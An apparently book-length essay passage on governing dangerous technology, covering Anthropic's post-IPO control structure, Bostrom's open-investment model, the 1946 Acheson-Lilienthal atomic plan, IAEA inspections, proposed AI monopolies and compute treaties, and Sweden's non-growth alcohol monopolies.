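Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and founded the company in 2021. It has always been a public benefit corporation, and the main safeguard for its purpose is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing makes Anthropic the largest experiment so far in keeping a developer to its purpose while outside shareholders own much of it.

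The trust holds one special share, called Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, this share carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The filing also created a second special share, Class F, for a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares exist. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can decide. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

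| Power | OpenAI after October 2025 | Anthropic after its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint | The foundation appoints all the company's directors. | The trust elects four of seven directors. The founders' share decides the other three. |
| Remove | The foundation can remove directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. | The trust can remove its four directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive except through them. |
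| Veto | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. | The founders can block general shareholder proposals. The trust has to work through its directors. |
| Amend | The company's board must propose any change to its charter. Delaware's attorney general gets notice of significant ones. | The board must propose any change, and the founders' votes can usually carry or block it. |

Anthropic's protection against outside shareholders is about as strong as a listed company can make it. Buyers of ordinary shares cannot outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values Amazon's and Google's stakes at more than $100 billion each, but these companies too receive shares without votes.

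Protection against the founders is much weaker. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter's close reading of the filing, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. For this and a few other votes, employees get a special class of share, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's staff and founders would apparently not need to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff and chief executive did to defeat their board in November 2023. Tying the votes to charitable pledges should reduce the influence of personal wealth, but not the influence of loyalty to the founders or of a sincere belief that the company's growth is good for the world.

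One reason to allow some kind of override is that the trustees choose their own successors, so a trust that went badly wrong could otherwise stay that way permanently. A founder who copies this design should still ask who would use the override, because the people most likely to disagree with a trust about slowing down are those who run the company.

A trust also has to use its powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, reports that in early October the trust's appointees held three of the board's six seats, because one of its four directors had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. The chief executive could normally break a tied vote. The trust was supposed to choose a majority of the board, but for about five months it had chosen only half, without anyone needing to amend the rules. The trust agreement was also unpublished at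 that point, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

The founders' control can end. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share and the employees' shares disappear without payment. The board then divides into three groups that serve three-year terms, which slows a takeover because a buyer of ordinary shares could not replace every director at one meeting. The trust would become the main power in the company. thezvi thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, which would matter a great deal by then. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah,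 comes from global health, and that the two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may well be good at the work, but they will depend heavily on Anthropic's own staff to tell them what a model can do.

### What a charter lock leaves open

Anthropic's best-known safety promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell short, was in a published company policy and never in its charter. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Neither shareholders nor the trust had to vote on the change because it altered a company policy, so rules about who chooses the directors do not prevent such changes.

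The new condition is easy to defend, because a developer that stops while equally capable and less careful rivals continue may lose its influence and prevent nothing. But the condition makes the promise weakest when several developers are close in capability, which is when competition is most likely to make them careless.

Anthropic's more recent statements differ on whether it would slow down for safety. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, since it regards pacing as something the whole industry must do. The prospectus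 is probably the better guide to what the company will do, because the law severely punishes misstatements in such documents.

Anthropic could afford a pause of several months, but one of several years would be very hard to survive. At the end of September it had committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so a full year at that rate would bring in slightly less than the amount due. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the share sale added about $79.4 billion. Together these would cover the first year's commitments three times over with no revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. A longer pause would be harder because Anthropic must pay many of its suppliers whether or not it uses their computers. The special shares keep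 investors from dismissing the directors, but they don't release the company from these payments.

The purpose is also broad. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found that Anthropic promised in its 2021 founding certificate to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and that every later certificate up to 2024 used a revised wording. The version now in force refers to the long-term benefit of humanity. Both wordings commit the company to building advanced AI and neither names any circumstance in which it must stop, so a director could approve almost any release in good faith under either.

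A narrower clause would be easier to enforce than a general statement of purpose. A charter could say, for example, that the company may not train a model above a stated capability until named outsiders have confirmed that specified safeguards work, and that only those outsiders can waive the rule. Such a clause would soon be outdated, because tests and models change within months, and it would frighten investors more. These drawbacks help explain why developers lock in how directors are chosen and leave the rest to judgement.

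### Bostrom's case for ordinary shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that new structures of this kind would hold under extreme pressure. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Bostrom would leave its development to one or more companies in which people and governments worldwide can buy shares. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

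Bostrom's main reason is that property rights are old and well tested. Courts, investors and governments know how to defend them, whereas nobody knows how a purpose-made trust will behave in a crisis. Wide ownership is meant to strengthen this protection. If sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and influential people in many countries own the company, they all have a reason to object if somebody seizes it. Rival states also get a share of the profits and some say in the company, which may make them a little less eager to race. The plan also needs little new law. Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo", and says he puts it forward without a very high level of conviction, so that people can compare it with other options.

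Bostrom also argues that it is fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's people, held equal stakes in a nationalised AI project and everybody else held none, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is very unequal but slightly less so.

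The arithmetic is right, but it compares open ownership only with nationalisation, so it doesn't show that ordinary shareholders would do better than a foundation or a trust. It also measures money more than control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and go to founders and other key parties. He would prefer both profits and votes to spread widely, but the company could fit most of his description without spreading the votes.

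Anthropic's listing is close to that case. The company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). These investors can share in the profits, but four founders can outvote all of them. Bostrom allows for public benefit corporations, so he might count this as a version of his model with a novel trust added. Critics of the trust could reply that it adds uncertainty and mostly protects the people in charge.

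Listing did give ordinary shareholders one tool, which is easier access to the courts. To sue to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's duty, shareholders normally need to hold 2% of its shares between them. If the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough, which a medium-sized charity can find. Two per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion at the offer price. Such a suit would be hard to win, since the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it. Even so, the threat of having to explain a decision in court has some value, and private developers don't face it from the public.

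For containment, the larger problem is that Bostrom's model leaves nearly all the power to stop the company with the government. The host state can block a product or halt the training of more advanced models until the company meets its standards. But millions of shareholders, including foreign governments, would own shares that lose value whenever the state does this. The same owners who would resist a seizure would probably resist a shutdown. Bostrom expects shareholders to care about more than profit because they also have to live in the world the company creates. However, a pension fund with a small stake in one AI company has very little influence over whether a catastrophe happens, even though it has a great deal to lose from one.

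Bostrom's argument is strongest against founders who believe that an unusual charter makes government unnecessary. It is less useful to those who expect government to be slow, because nothing inside his company would make it stop except its owners' patience and its directors' conscience.

### Another racer

Some people think that a careful developer should not exist, however good its charter, because it hires scarce researchers, attracts investment and forces its competitors to hurry. OpenAI is the obvious example. Hassabis had hoped to manage the dangers by gathering the best researchers into one team. Mallaby writes that for people who shared that hope, OpenAI's arrival "represented the Fall". OpenAI's founders wanted AI to benefit everyone and did not trust Google with it. Seven years after its founding, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google reorganised its laboratories to catch up.

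The same thing then happened to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left because they wanted a more careful company, and by 2026 Anthropic was one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes its core business plan in its filing as using AI to build better AI, and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Each new developer had a sincere safety argument for joining the race, but each also added another competitor.

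It is harder to say what would have happened otherwise. Google's researchers had published many of the key ideas, and some other company would very likely have turned them into a popular product within a few years. The single careful laboratory that some people wanted would also have been a team at Google, under the control of an owner that had refused to be bound by Project Mario.

Careful developers reply that they can influence a technology only if they are at its frontier. Safety researchers need the most capable models to study, governments consult the firms that build them, and rivals copy practices that a successful competitor has shown to be affordable. There is some evidence for this. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems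 and staff. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match the commitment, which he probably would not have done so quickly if a think tank had proposed it.

The reply is weaker than its supporters need, because the influence has so far produced commitments that require little sacrifice. Accepting evaluators does not delay a model unless somebody acts on what they find. Slowing down would be a larger sacrifice, and Anthropic is waiting for everyone else before it does so. OpenAI made a stronger promise in its 2018 charter, which said that it would stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first, and start assisting it. OpenAI has not done this for any project. METR and Redwood were able to investigate the Hugging Face breach without building a frontier model of their own, although OpenAI had to give them access.

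How much the objection matters depends on who founds the organisation. An existing leader that left the frontier would give up whatever influence it has and remove only one competitor among several. A new developer would have to spend many billions of dollars on computers before it could influence anyone, and would be behind for its first years. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes a pause depend on having a significant lead, so a newcomer with the same policy would not pause under it until it had overtaken everyone else.

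## Placing the dangerous work in one organisation's hands

If every careful developer adds another competitor, one remedy is to let a single organisation do the dangerous work and ban everyone else from doing it. The most detailed plan of this kind dates from March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, had asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. They were David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own every dangerous stage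 of the work.

### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

The consultants started out trying to make inspection work. Under the common plan at the time, each country would run its own atomic industry, promise not to build bombs and admit international inspectors. After seven weeks of study, all five consultants rejected that plan.

Much of the work that leads to a reactor also leads to a bomb, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its operators intended. By one estimate, a single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as meters. They would also need to track where scientists worked, and probably students too.

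Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would take jobs in policing and auditing, which would give them a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency that did no research of its own would also fall behind, and its staff could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants worried most about rivalry between countries. If countries owned the plants, each would suspect its neighbours of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. The consultants still thought inspection was vital, but they wanted to change who did the dangerous work so that there would be far less to inspect.

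### What the Authority would own

They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, turning it into material that can explode, and building the weapon. The Authority would have a monopoly on:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs;
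- reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

Countries and companies would keep everything else, including radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and, eventually, about half of all atomic power. They would lease their fuel from the Authority, whose engineers would visit to give advice and would notice anything odd. The Authority would do its own research on explosives so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made a safe activity dangerous.

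The monopoly would make cheating much easier to recognise, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. If countries were allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would learn very little from finding a mine. The Authority could take evidence of a hidden plant to an international court and ask for access.

All this depended on uranium being indispensable, and the consultants were right that it was. They did not expect anyone to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a bomb in 1952. That bomb still needed a fission explosion to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered it too.

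The consultants were less accurate about "denaturing", which meant mixing bomb material with something that made it useless for weapons unless removed with great effort. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the 1940s negotiations and their lessons for AI, says this is not technically possible. That is a little too strong for uranium, since ordinary reactor fuel is too dilute for a bomb, but it is right for plutonium. Much of the supposedly safe industry would therefore have needed closer supervision than the consultants planned.

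### Seizure as a warning

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries that hosted them. The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. Instead, they wanted the Authority's charter to spread mines, plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had much more than its rivals.

A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions, and other countries would still have similar plants within their own borders. The Authority would also keep stocks small and, where possible, in forms unsuitable for bombs, so the government would need time to make a weapon. The plan was meant to ensure that, at worst, the great powers would return to an arms race from roughly equal positions and with some notice.

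But a warning only gives other governments time to respond, and they may not use it. The arrangement also requires several sites to maintain a balance between rivals, which conflicts with the usual instinct to keep something dangerous in one well-guarded place.

### What Baruch changed, and why Stalin refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their proposal. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

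Zaidi and Dafoe describe the main changes:

- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
- Punishment would be swift and certain, and might include atomic attack.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.
- Private companies would mine and refine uranium, with the Authority only licensing or inspecting them.

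The last change damaged the design most, though it gets less attention than the veto. Once companies may lawfully mine uranium, an unfamiliar mine is no longer a clear warning, and inspectors again have to judge the intentions of whoever runs it.

The United States and the Soviet Union each asked the other to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* relayed his terms to the Australian government: production would stop only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy their stocks within three months.

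Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the veto, an aim that delegates privately called "unrealistic" from the first day, according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with critics of the period that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war or do nothing, however the UN voted.

The Soviet government had better reasons to object. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow could bargain only with what the Americans didn't know about its scientific progress and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to disclose both before he decided whether to make a deal. Inspectors could find targets for a preventive attack, and some American generals were arguing for one. Soviet officials expected the United States and its allies to dominate any agency under the UN. By then, Stalin had also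 committed himself to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

American support was weak too. Many officials thought the United States would keep its nuclear monopoly for years, so they had little fear of an arms race. Ten of the Commission's twelve members backed the American approach in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood to mean a veto later. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

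The consultants had left the order of concessions to the negotiators because they thought it would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. The talks then stalled over that order. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the talks, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to the state. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

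The Soviet case suggests that the sovereignty countries give up in arms control can have real military value, because a map of uranium plants would help bomber crews find them. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, treats that sovereignty as largely symbolic.

### Inspection without ownership

In 1957 governments settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material without owning the industry. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They aim to detect quickly the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency estimates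 that a first bomb would take roughly these amounts.

This system is good at accounting for what countries declare but was much worse at finding what they hid. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, though countries may decline it.

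Even when inspectors detect a danger, they may not be able to stop it. In 1992 they found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By mid-2025 the agency had counted more than 400 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, but had no power to take it away. An Atomic Development Authority would have owned that uranium and the plant that enriched it.

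Still, the consultants were too pessimistic when they saw "no prospect" of security in a system like this. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Inspectors deserve only part of the credit, because American alliances and pressure also kept several countries from building bombs. The treaty also left the great powers' arsenals alone, although the consultants most wanted to end the rivalry between those powers. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post written with AI in mind, draws the lesson that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

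### The shared plant that leaked

Urenco is the closest anyone has come to building the Authority's production side. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed by treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium together in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. A committee of the three governments must approve any transfer of the technology. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. Urenco sells reactor fuel at a profit and has lasted more than fifty years.

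It also failed badly once. In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. Late in 1974 he spent about two weeks in a restricted part of the plant at Almelo, translating German centrifuge designs into Dutch for the partner. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and, just as usefully, the names of the parts suppliers. Pakistan enriched uranium for its bombs with centrifuges based on those designs. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

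Khan got into the three governments' centrifuge project through a subcontractor, and he saw the most sensitive drawings because two of the partners worked in different languages. Sharing a project among countries creates many weak points like these, and the committee at the top sees few of them. The governments were stricter in the 2000s, when a French company bought centrifuges of this type. They let it run the machines without access to the technology inside. An AI body could do much the same by letting members query a model they cannot copy.

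### When the owner has to make money

The United States tried giving a security task to an ordinary company. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads, enough for about 20,000 bombs, and sell it as reactor fuel. The sole American buyer was the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), then a government body. In 1998 the government sold USEC to private shareholders and left it in charge of the purchases.

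This gave the company two conflicting aims. To serve national security, it needed to buy Russian material quickly and reliably. But each shipment replaced fuel from USEC's own plants, which were expensive to run below capacity, and after market prices fell, it lost money on the Russian contract. In 1999 it asked for federal help and considered giving up its role as buyer. Joseph Stiglitz, who had opposed the sale as President Clinton's chief economic adviser, later wrote that USEC had turned down a Russian offer of extra material and kept the refusal quiet.

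The purchases reached 500 tonnes on schedule in December 2013. By then the US government had paid to rescue part of the deal, and the two sides had tied the price to the market. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. The arrangement worked because the government kept intervening, which is expensive but better than hoping directors will accept losses in the national interest. A founder could avoid the problem by paying the organisation a fee for the security task, so that doing it well doesn't hurt its main business.

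### How much safer is one holder than five?

The basic argument for a single owner is that fewer holders mean fewer opportunities for a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation holding a technology has a 2% chance of a leak each year, and that leaks are independent. Five holders over ten years give 50 opportunities for a leak, so the probability of no leak is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With one holder, there are only ten, and the probability is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

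Together, the five have a 9.6% chance of at least one leak each year. A single holder is safer as long as its own yearly risk stays below that, even if it is less careful than each of the five.

But leaks are often not independent. Five laboratories may rely on the same security software and fail together when an attacker finds a flaw in it. In the extreme case, where every leak hits all five at once, concentrating the work in one laboratory makes it no safer.

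Counting holders is also difficult, because each plant and contractor brings its own risk. Urenco was one company, but Khan could have approached it through three countries and many suppliers. The Atomic Development Authority would have been one owner with plants all over the world. Such a body might count as closer to five holders than to one.

The sum also leaves out abuse. An organisation that never leaks anything and uses its monopoly to dominate everyone else gets a perfect score.

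Secret rivals can reverse the result. Suppose a ban drives one group underground, where it has no outside checks and a 10% chance of a leak each year. The chance that neither the lawful monopoly nor its hidden rival has a leak in ten years is (0.98 × 0.90)^10, or about 28%. That is lower than the chance for five holders working in the open, so a monopoly offers little protection unless it can find groups that ignore the ban.

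### Three versions for AI

The proposal closest to the Authority is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). MAGIC would be the only place where anyone could lawfully train the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below a computing limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic). MAGIC's scientists would first try to match existing models with provably safe designs, and would stop if they could not.

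To find outsiders, member countries would make cloud companies, which rent out computing power, block any larger run, and would keep a directory of advanced chips. According to the proposal, cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they host. But a government or company with its own data centre does not need a cloud provider, so members would have to rely mostly on the chip directory to find it. To deter outsiders, members would cut off exports of chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated, and share the scientific and economic benefits with those that joined.

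MAGIC also leaves out the Authority's protection against seizure. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer one highly secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore, although they mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. If the host country or an army seized the single site, nobody else would have an equivalent. A thief could also copy a finished model and leave the original running, so there might be no warning.

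A joint laboratory can also exist without a ban. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two. In the Frontier AI Collaborative, governments and companies would jointly build or acquire advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it. The paper compares this with the Atomic Development Authority and the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel. The AI Safety Project would bring researchers and large computers together to work on making AI safe, much as CERN does for particle physics.

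Neither laboratory would look for people doing the dangerous work elsewhere. Ho and colleagues give that job to a separate body that would set international standards and might monitor compliance or control inputs such as chips. The laboratories would influence countries mainly by offering access, which they consider a more speculative way of persuading countries to accept rules. They also worry that the Safety Project might not get good enough access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the firms that need them. Without a ban on work elsewhere, a joint laboratory at the frontier would be another competitor, though perhaps a careful one.

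*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) also assigns inspection and development to separate bodies. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules, while a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would develop frontier AI. This arrangement would be easier to negotiate than a world monopoly, but it seems to leave China as a competitor.

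The third version would stop the dangerous work altogether, at least for some decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and outlaw research towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only when conditions were much safer, which might include a single project under global monitoring.

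Their plan for finding outsiders is the most thorough:

- Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
- Members would track new chips from the few factories that make them.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
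- Inspectors would have continuing access to the monitored chips, at least until devices on the chips themselves could report how people were using them.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense for the higher threshold. Sixteen chips running at half their rated speed would need two to four years to reach 10^24 operations, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. But they could reach 10^22 in one or two weeks, so many runs that legally need approval could go unseen.

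Deterrence would start with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to unspecified ways of disrupting a project. The United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the agreement, each could verify compliance with its own methods, and the commitments would grow in stages from modest exchanges of information. These terms apply a lesson from 1946, perhaps unintentionally, because neither country would have to trust an agency that the other's allies controlled. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

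### Power, lost benefits and work that nobody can see

A body with a monopoly on the most powerful technology could become more dangerous than the companies it replaced. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Their treaty would prevent anyone from having one, and they would limit the inspectors' powers through narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries.

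That answer is reasonable for a halt, but it works less well for MAGIC, which would eventually build powerful general systems itself and be the only organisation to have them. Shared membership helps if the members keep control of the staff. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have had a cruder safeguard, because its plants would have been in countries whose armies could have taken them back. A laboratory with a sufficiently capable AI may be harder to overrule.

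Supporters of all these plans accept losing some benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues would let specialised AI flourish and expect MAGIC to produce medical discoveries for its members, but they concede that central control could slow research, including safety research. Scher and colleagues would let people go on using current models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. However, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing to train as their treaty would allow. A company could keep using a model like that but could not train a replacement on the same scale.

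They defend the sacrifice by comparing it with a 10% chance of human extinction, which they say many experts accept. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller would find the sacrifice much harder to justify. An organisation that needs support from people with both views will have trouble keeping that support for decades.

Software is the hardest problem. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 in a little over four years, which would put it outside the monitored range. A single invention can cause a much larger drop at once, as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, did when it cut the requirement about sevenfold.

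Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as methods improve and keep MAGIC's own discoveries secret. Scher and colleagues object that lowering it would eventually mean monitoring ordinary people's computers, so they would ban research into better methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the ban.

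This might catch a large project that needed to test its ideas, but it would be much less likely to catch a few people who kept theirs secret until they were ready. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, which compares non-proliferation, verified restrictions and international monopoly, concludes that the difficulties of verification may have no technical solution. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

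The consultants of 1946 rejected a system in which inspectors had to keep track of scientists, question them and know as much as they did. They could avoid it because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which an authority could own or guard. An AI authority could do the same with chips for as long as dangerous training needs thousands of them. Once training no longer needs that many, the authority would have to watch people instead.

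## Running a business that does not seek growth

A more modest use of a monopoly than owning dangerous research is to sell a harmful product to people who want it without trying to sell them more. Sweden has the longest record of running a business that deliberately avoids growth. Its towns began selling spirits this way in the nineteenth century, and the state still sells most alcohol on the same principle.

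### The Gothenburg system

The town of Falun devised the arrangement in 1850, and Gothenburg developed it fully in 1865. Gothenburg had auctioned its licences to sell spirits, so the winners had to sell enough to recover what they had paid. Under the new system it gave the licences to a single company.

*The Temperance Movement* (Blomquist and von Koch, 1904) describes how the company removed the motive to sell more. Shareholders received only ordinary interest on their capital, and the rest of the profit went to public purposes. The managers of its public houses earned commission on food and soft drinks but not on spirits. *Temperance Question* (Thulin, 1914) says the shareholders' return was capped at 5%. Since extra sales brought shareholders nothing above that, the company could leave licences unused. In about 1905 it used only 44 of its 61 licences for drinking on the premises.

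Between 1870 and 1900, the number of licences to sell spirits in Swedish towns fell from 216 to 80 per 100,000 inhabitants. Blomquist and von Koch also report that consumption of spirits per person fell by about 45% in Gothenburg over twenty years. *Gothenburg City*, a hostile visitor's account from about 1907, objects that such figures covered only the company's own sales, leaving out private wine and spirit merchants and some 600 places that sold beer. The objection is fair, because a drinker who switched from spirits to beer would reduce the company's sales but might not be drinking any less.

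In 1905 the company also sold about 1.2 million litres of spirits in bottles, compared with 650,000 at its bars. The visitor watched staff at one of its shops fill a customer's bottle, cork it and take the money in about half a minute. On Saturdays that shop sold up to 4,000 litres. Thulin, who was more sympathetic to the system, agrees that restrictions on the bars had sent drinkers to the bottle shops and increased drunkenness in homes and on the streets.

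Removing sellers' motive to push spirits had not limited how much a determined customer could buy. Gothenburg added a limit in October 1912 by requiring a personal permit, which it refused to people convicted of drunkenness. In 1914 Stockholm's company started recording each customer's purchases in a passbook.

### When towns wanted the money

At first the surplus paid for workers' welfare that the town had no legal duty to provide. It soon went into the town's general fund instead, which Blomquist and von Koch called "a step in the wrong direction". But they thought the change mattered less than people supposed, because money given for one purpose always frees other money to be spent elsewhere.

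Sales fees and company profits across Sweden grew from 2.27 million kronor a year in the early 1870s to 12.4 million in 1900, according to Blomquist and von Koch. Towns could keep a larger share of this money if they adopted the system, which partly explains why 87 of Sweden's 92 towns had done so.

By 1914, Thulin reports, towns' direct share in the profits had led some of them to oppose, or at least dislike, measures that would have reduced drinking. The councils that supervised the company now had a reason to want higher sales, even though its shareholders did not. *Gothenburg City* adds that councils had a motive to be lenient about public drunkenness, because arrests embarrassed a business in which they were partners. In the same account, a resident asks a company official why its bars are not on top of the hills, and the official replies that they would get no customers there.

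Norway learned from this. Berner explains in *Social Conditions* that its companies kept their profits out of municipal funds to avoid tempting the towns. From 1894, residents could also vote on whether to allow any sale of spirits. Consumption of spirits, measured as pure alcohol, fell from 2.8 litres per person in the early 1870s to 1.2 in the late 1890s. The votes make it hard to tell how much the profit rule contributed to the fall.

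Rowntree and Sherwell (1903), in *Public Control of the Liquor Traffic*, call Sweden's control inadequate and Norway's complete and efficient. They were British supporters of the system, and Berner was one of their informants, so their verdict is not independent. They also saw that central governments face the same temptation as towns. Russia's government ran its own spirit shops and could open more whenever it wanted revenue.

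### Sweden's monopoly today

In 1955 Sweden merged 41 regional companies into Systembolaget, a state-owned chain with the sole right to sell takeaway drinks stronger than 3.5% alcohol. The case study *Systembolaget* (Fredberg and Pregmark, 2026), written with help from the company's staff, describes the state's instructions as owner. The company should aim for a return on capital seven percentage points above the interest rate on ten-year government bonds. It must cover its costs but must not try to increase its volume or turnover. The state also looks at customer satisfaction and how responsible Swedes' attitudes to alcohol are.

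The target return is not a strict cap. In 2021 the actual return was 21.5%, roughly three times the target at that year's very low interest rates. But the profit was only 376 million kronor on a turnover of 38.1 billion, or about 1%, so pushing sales would have earned the state little in dividends.

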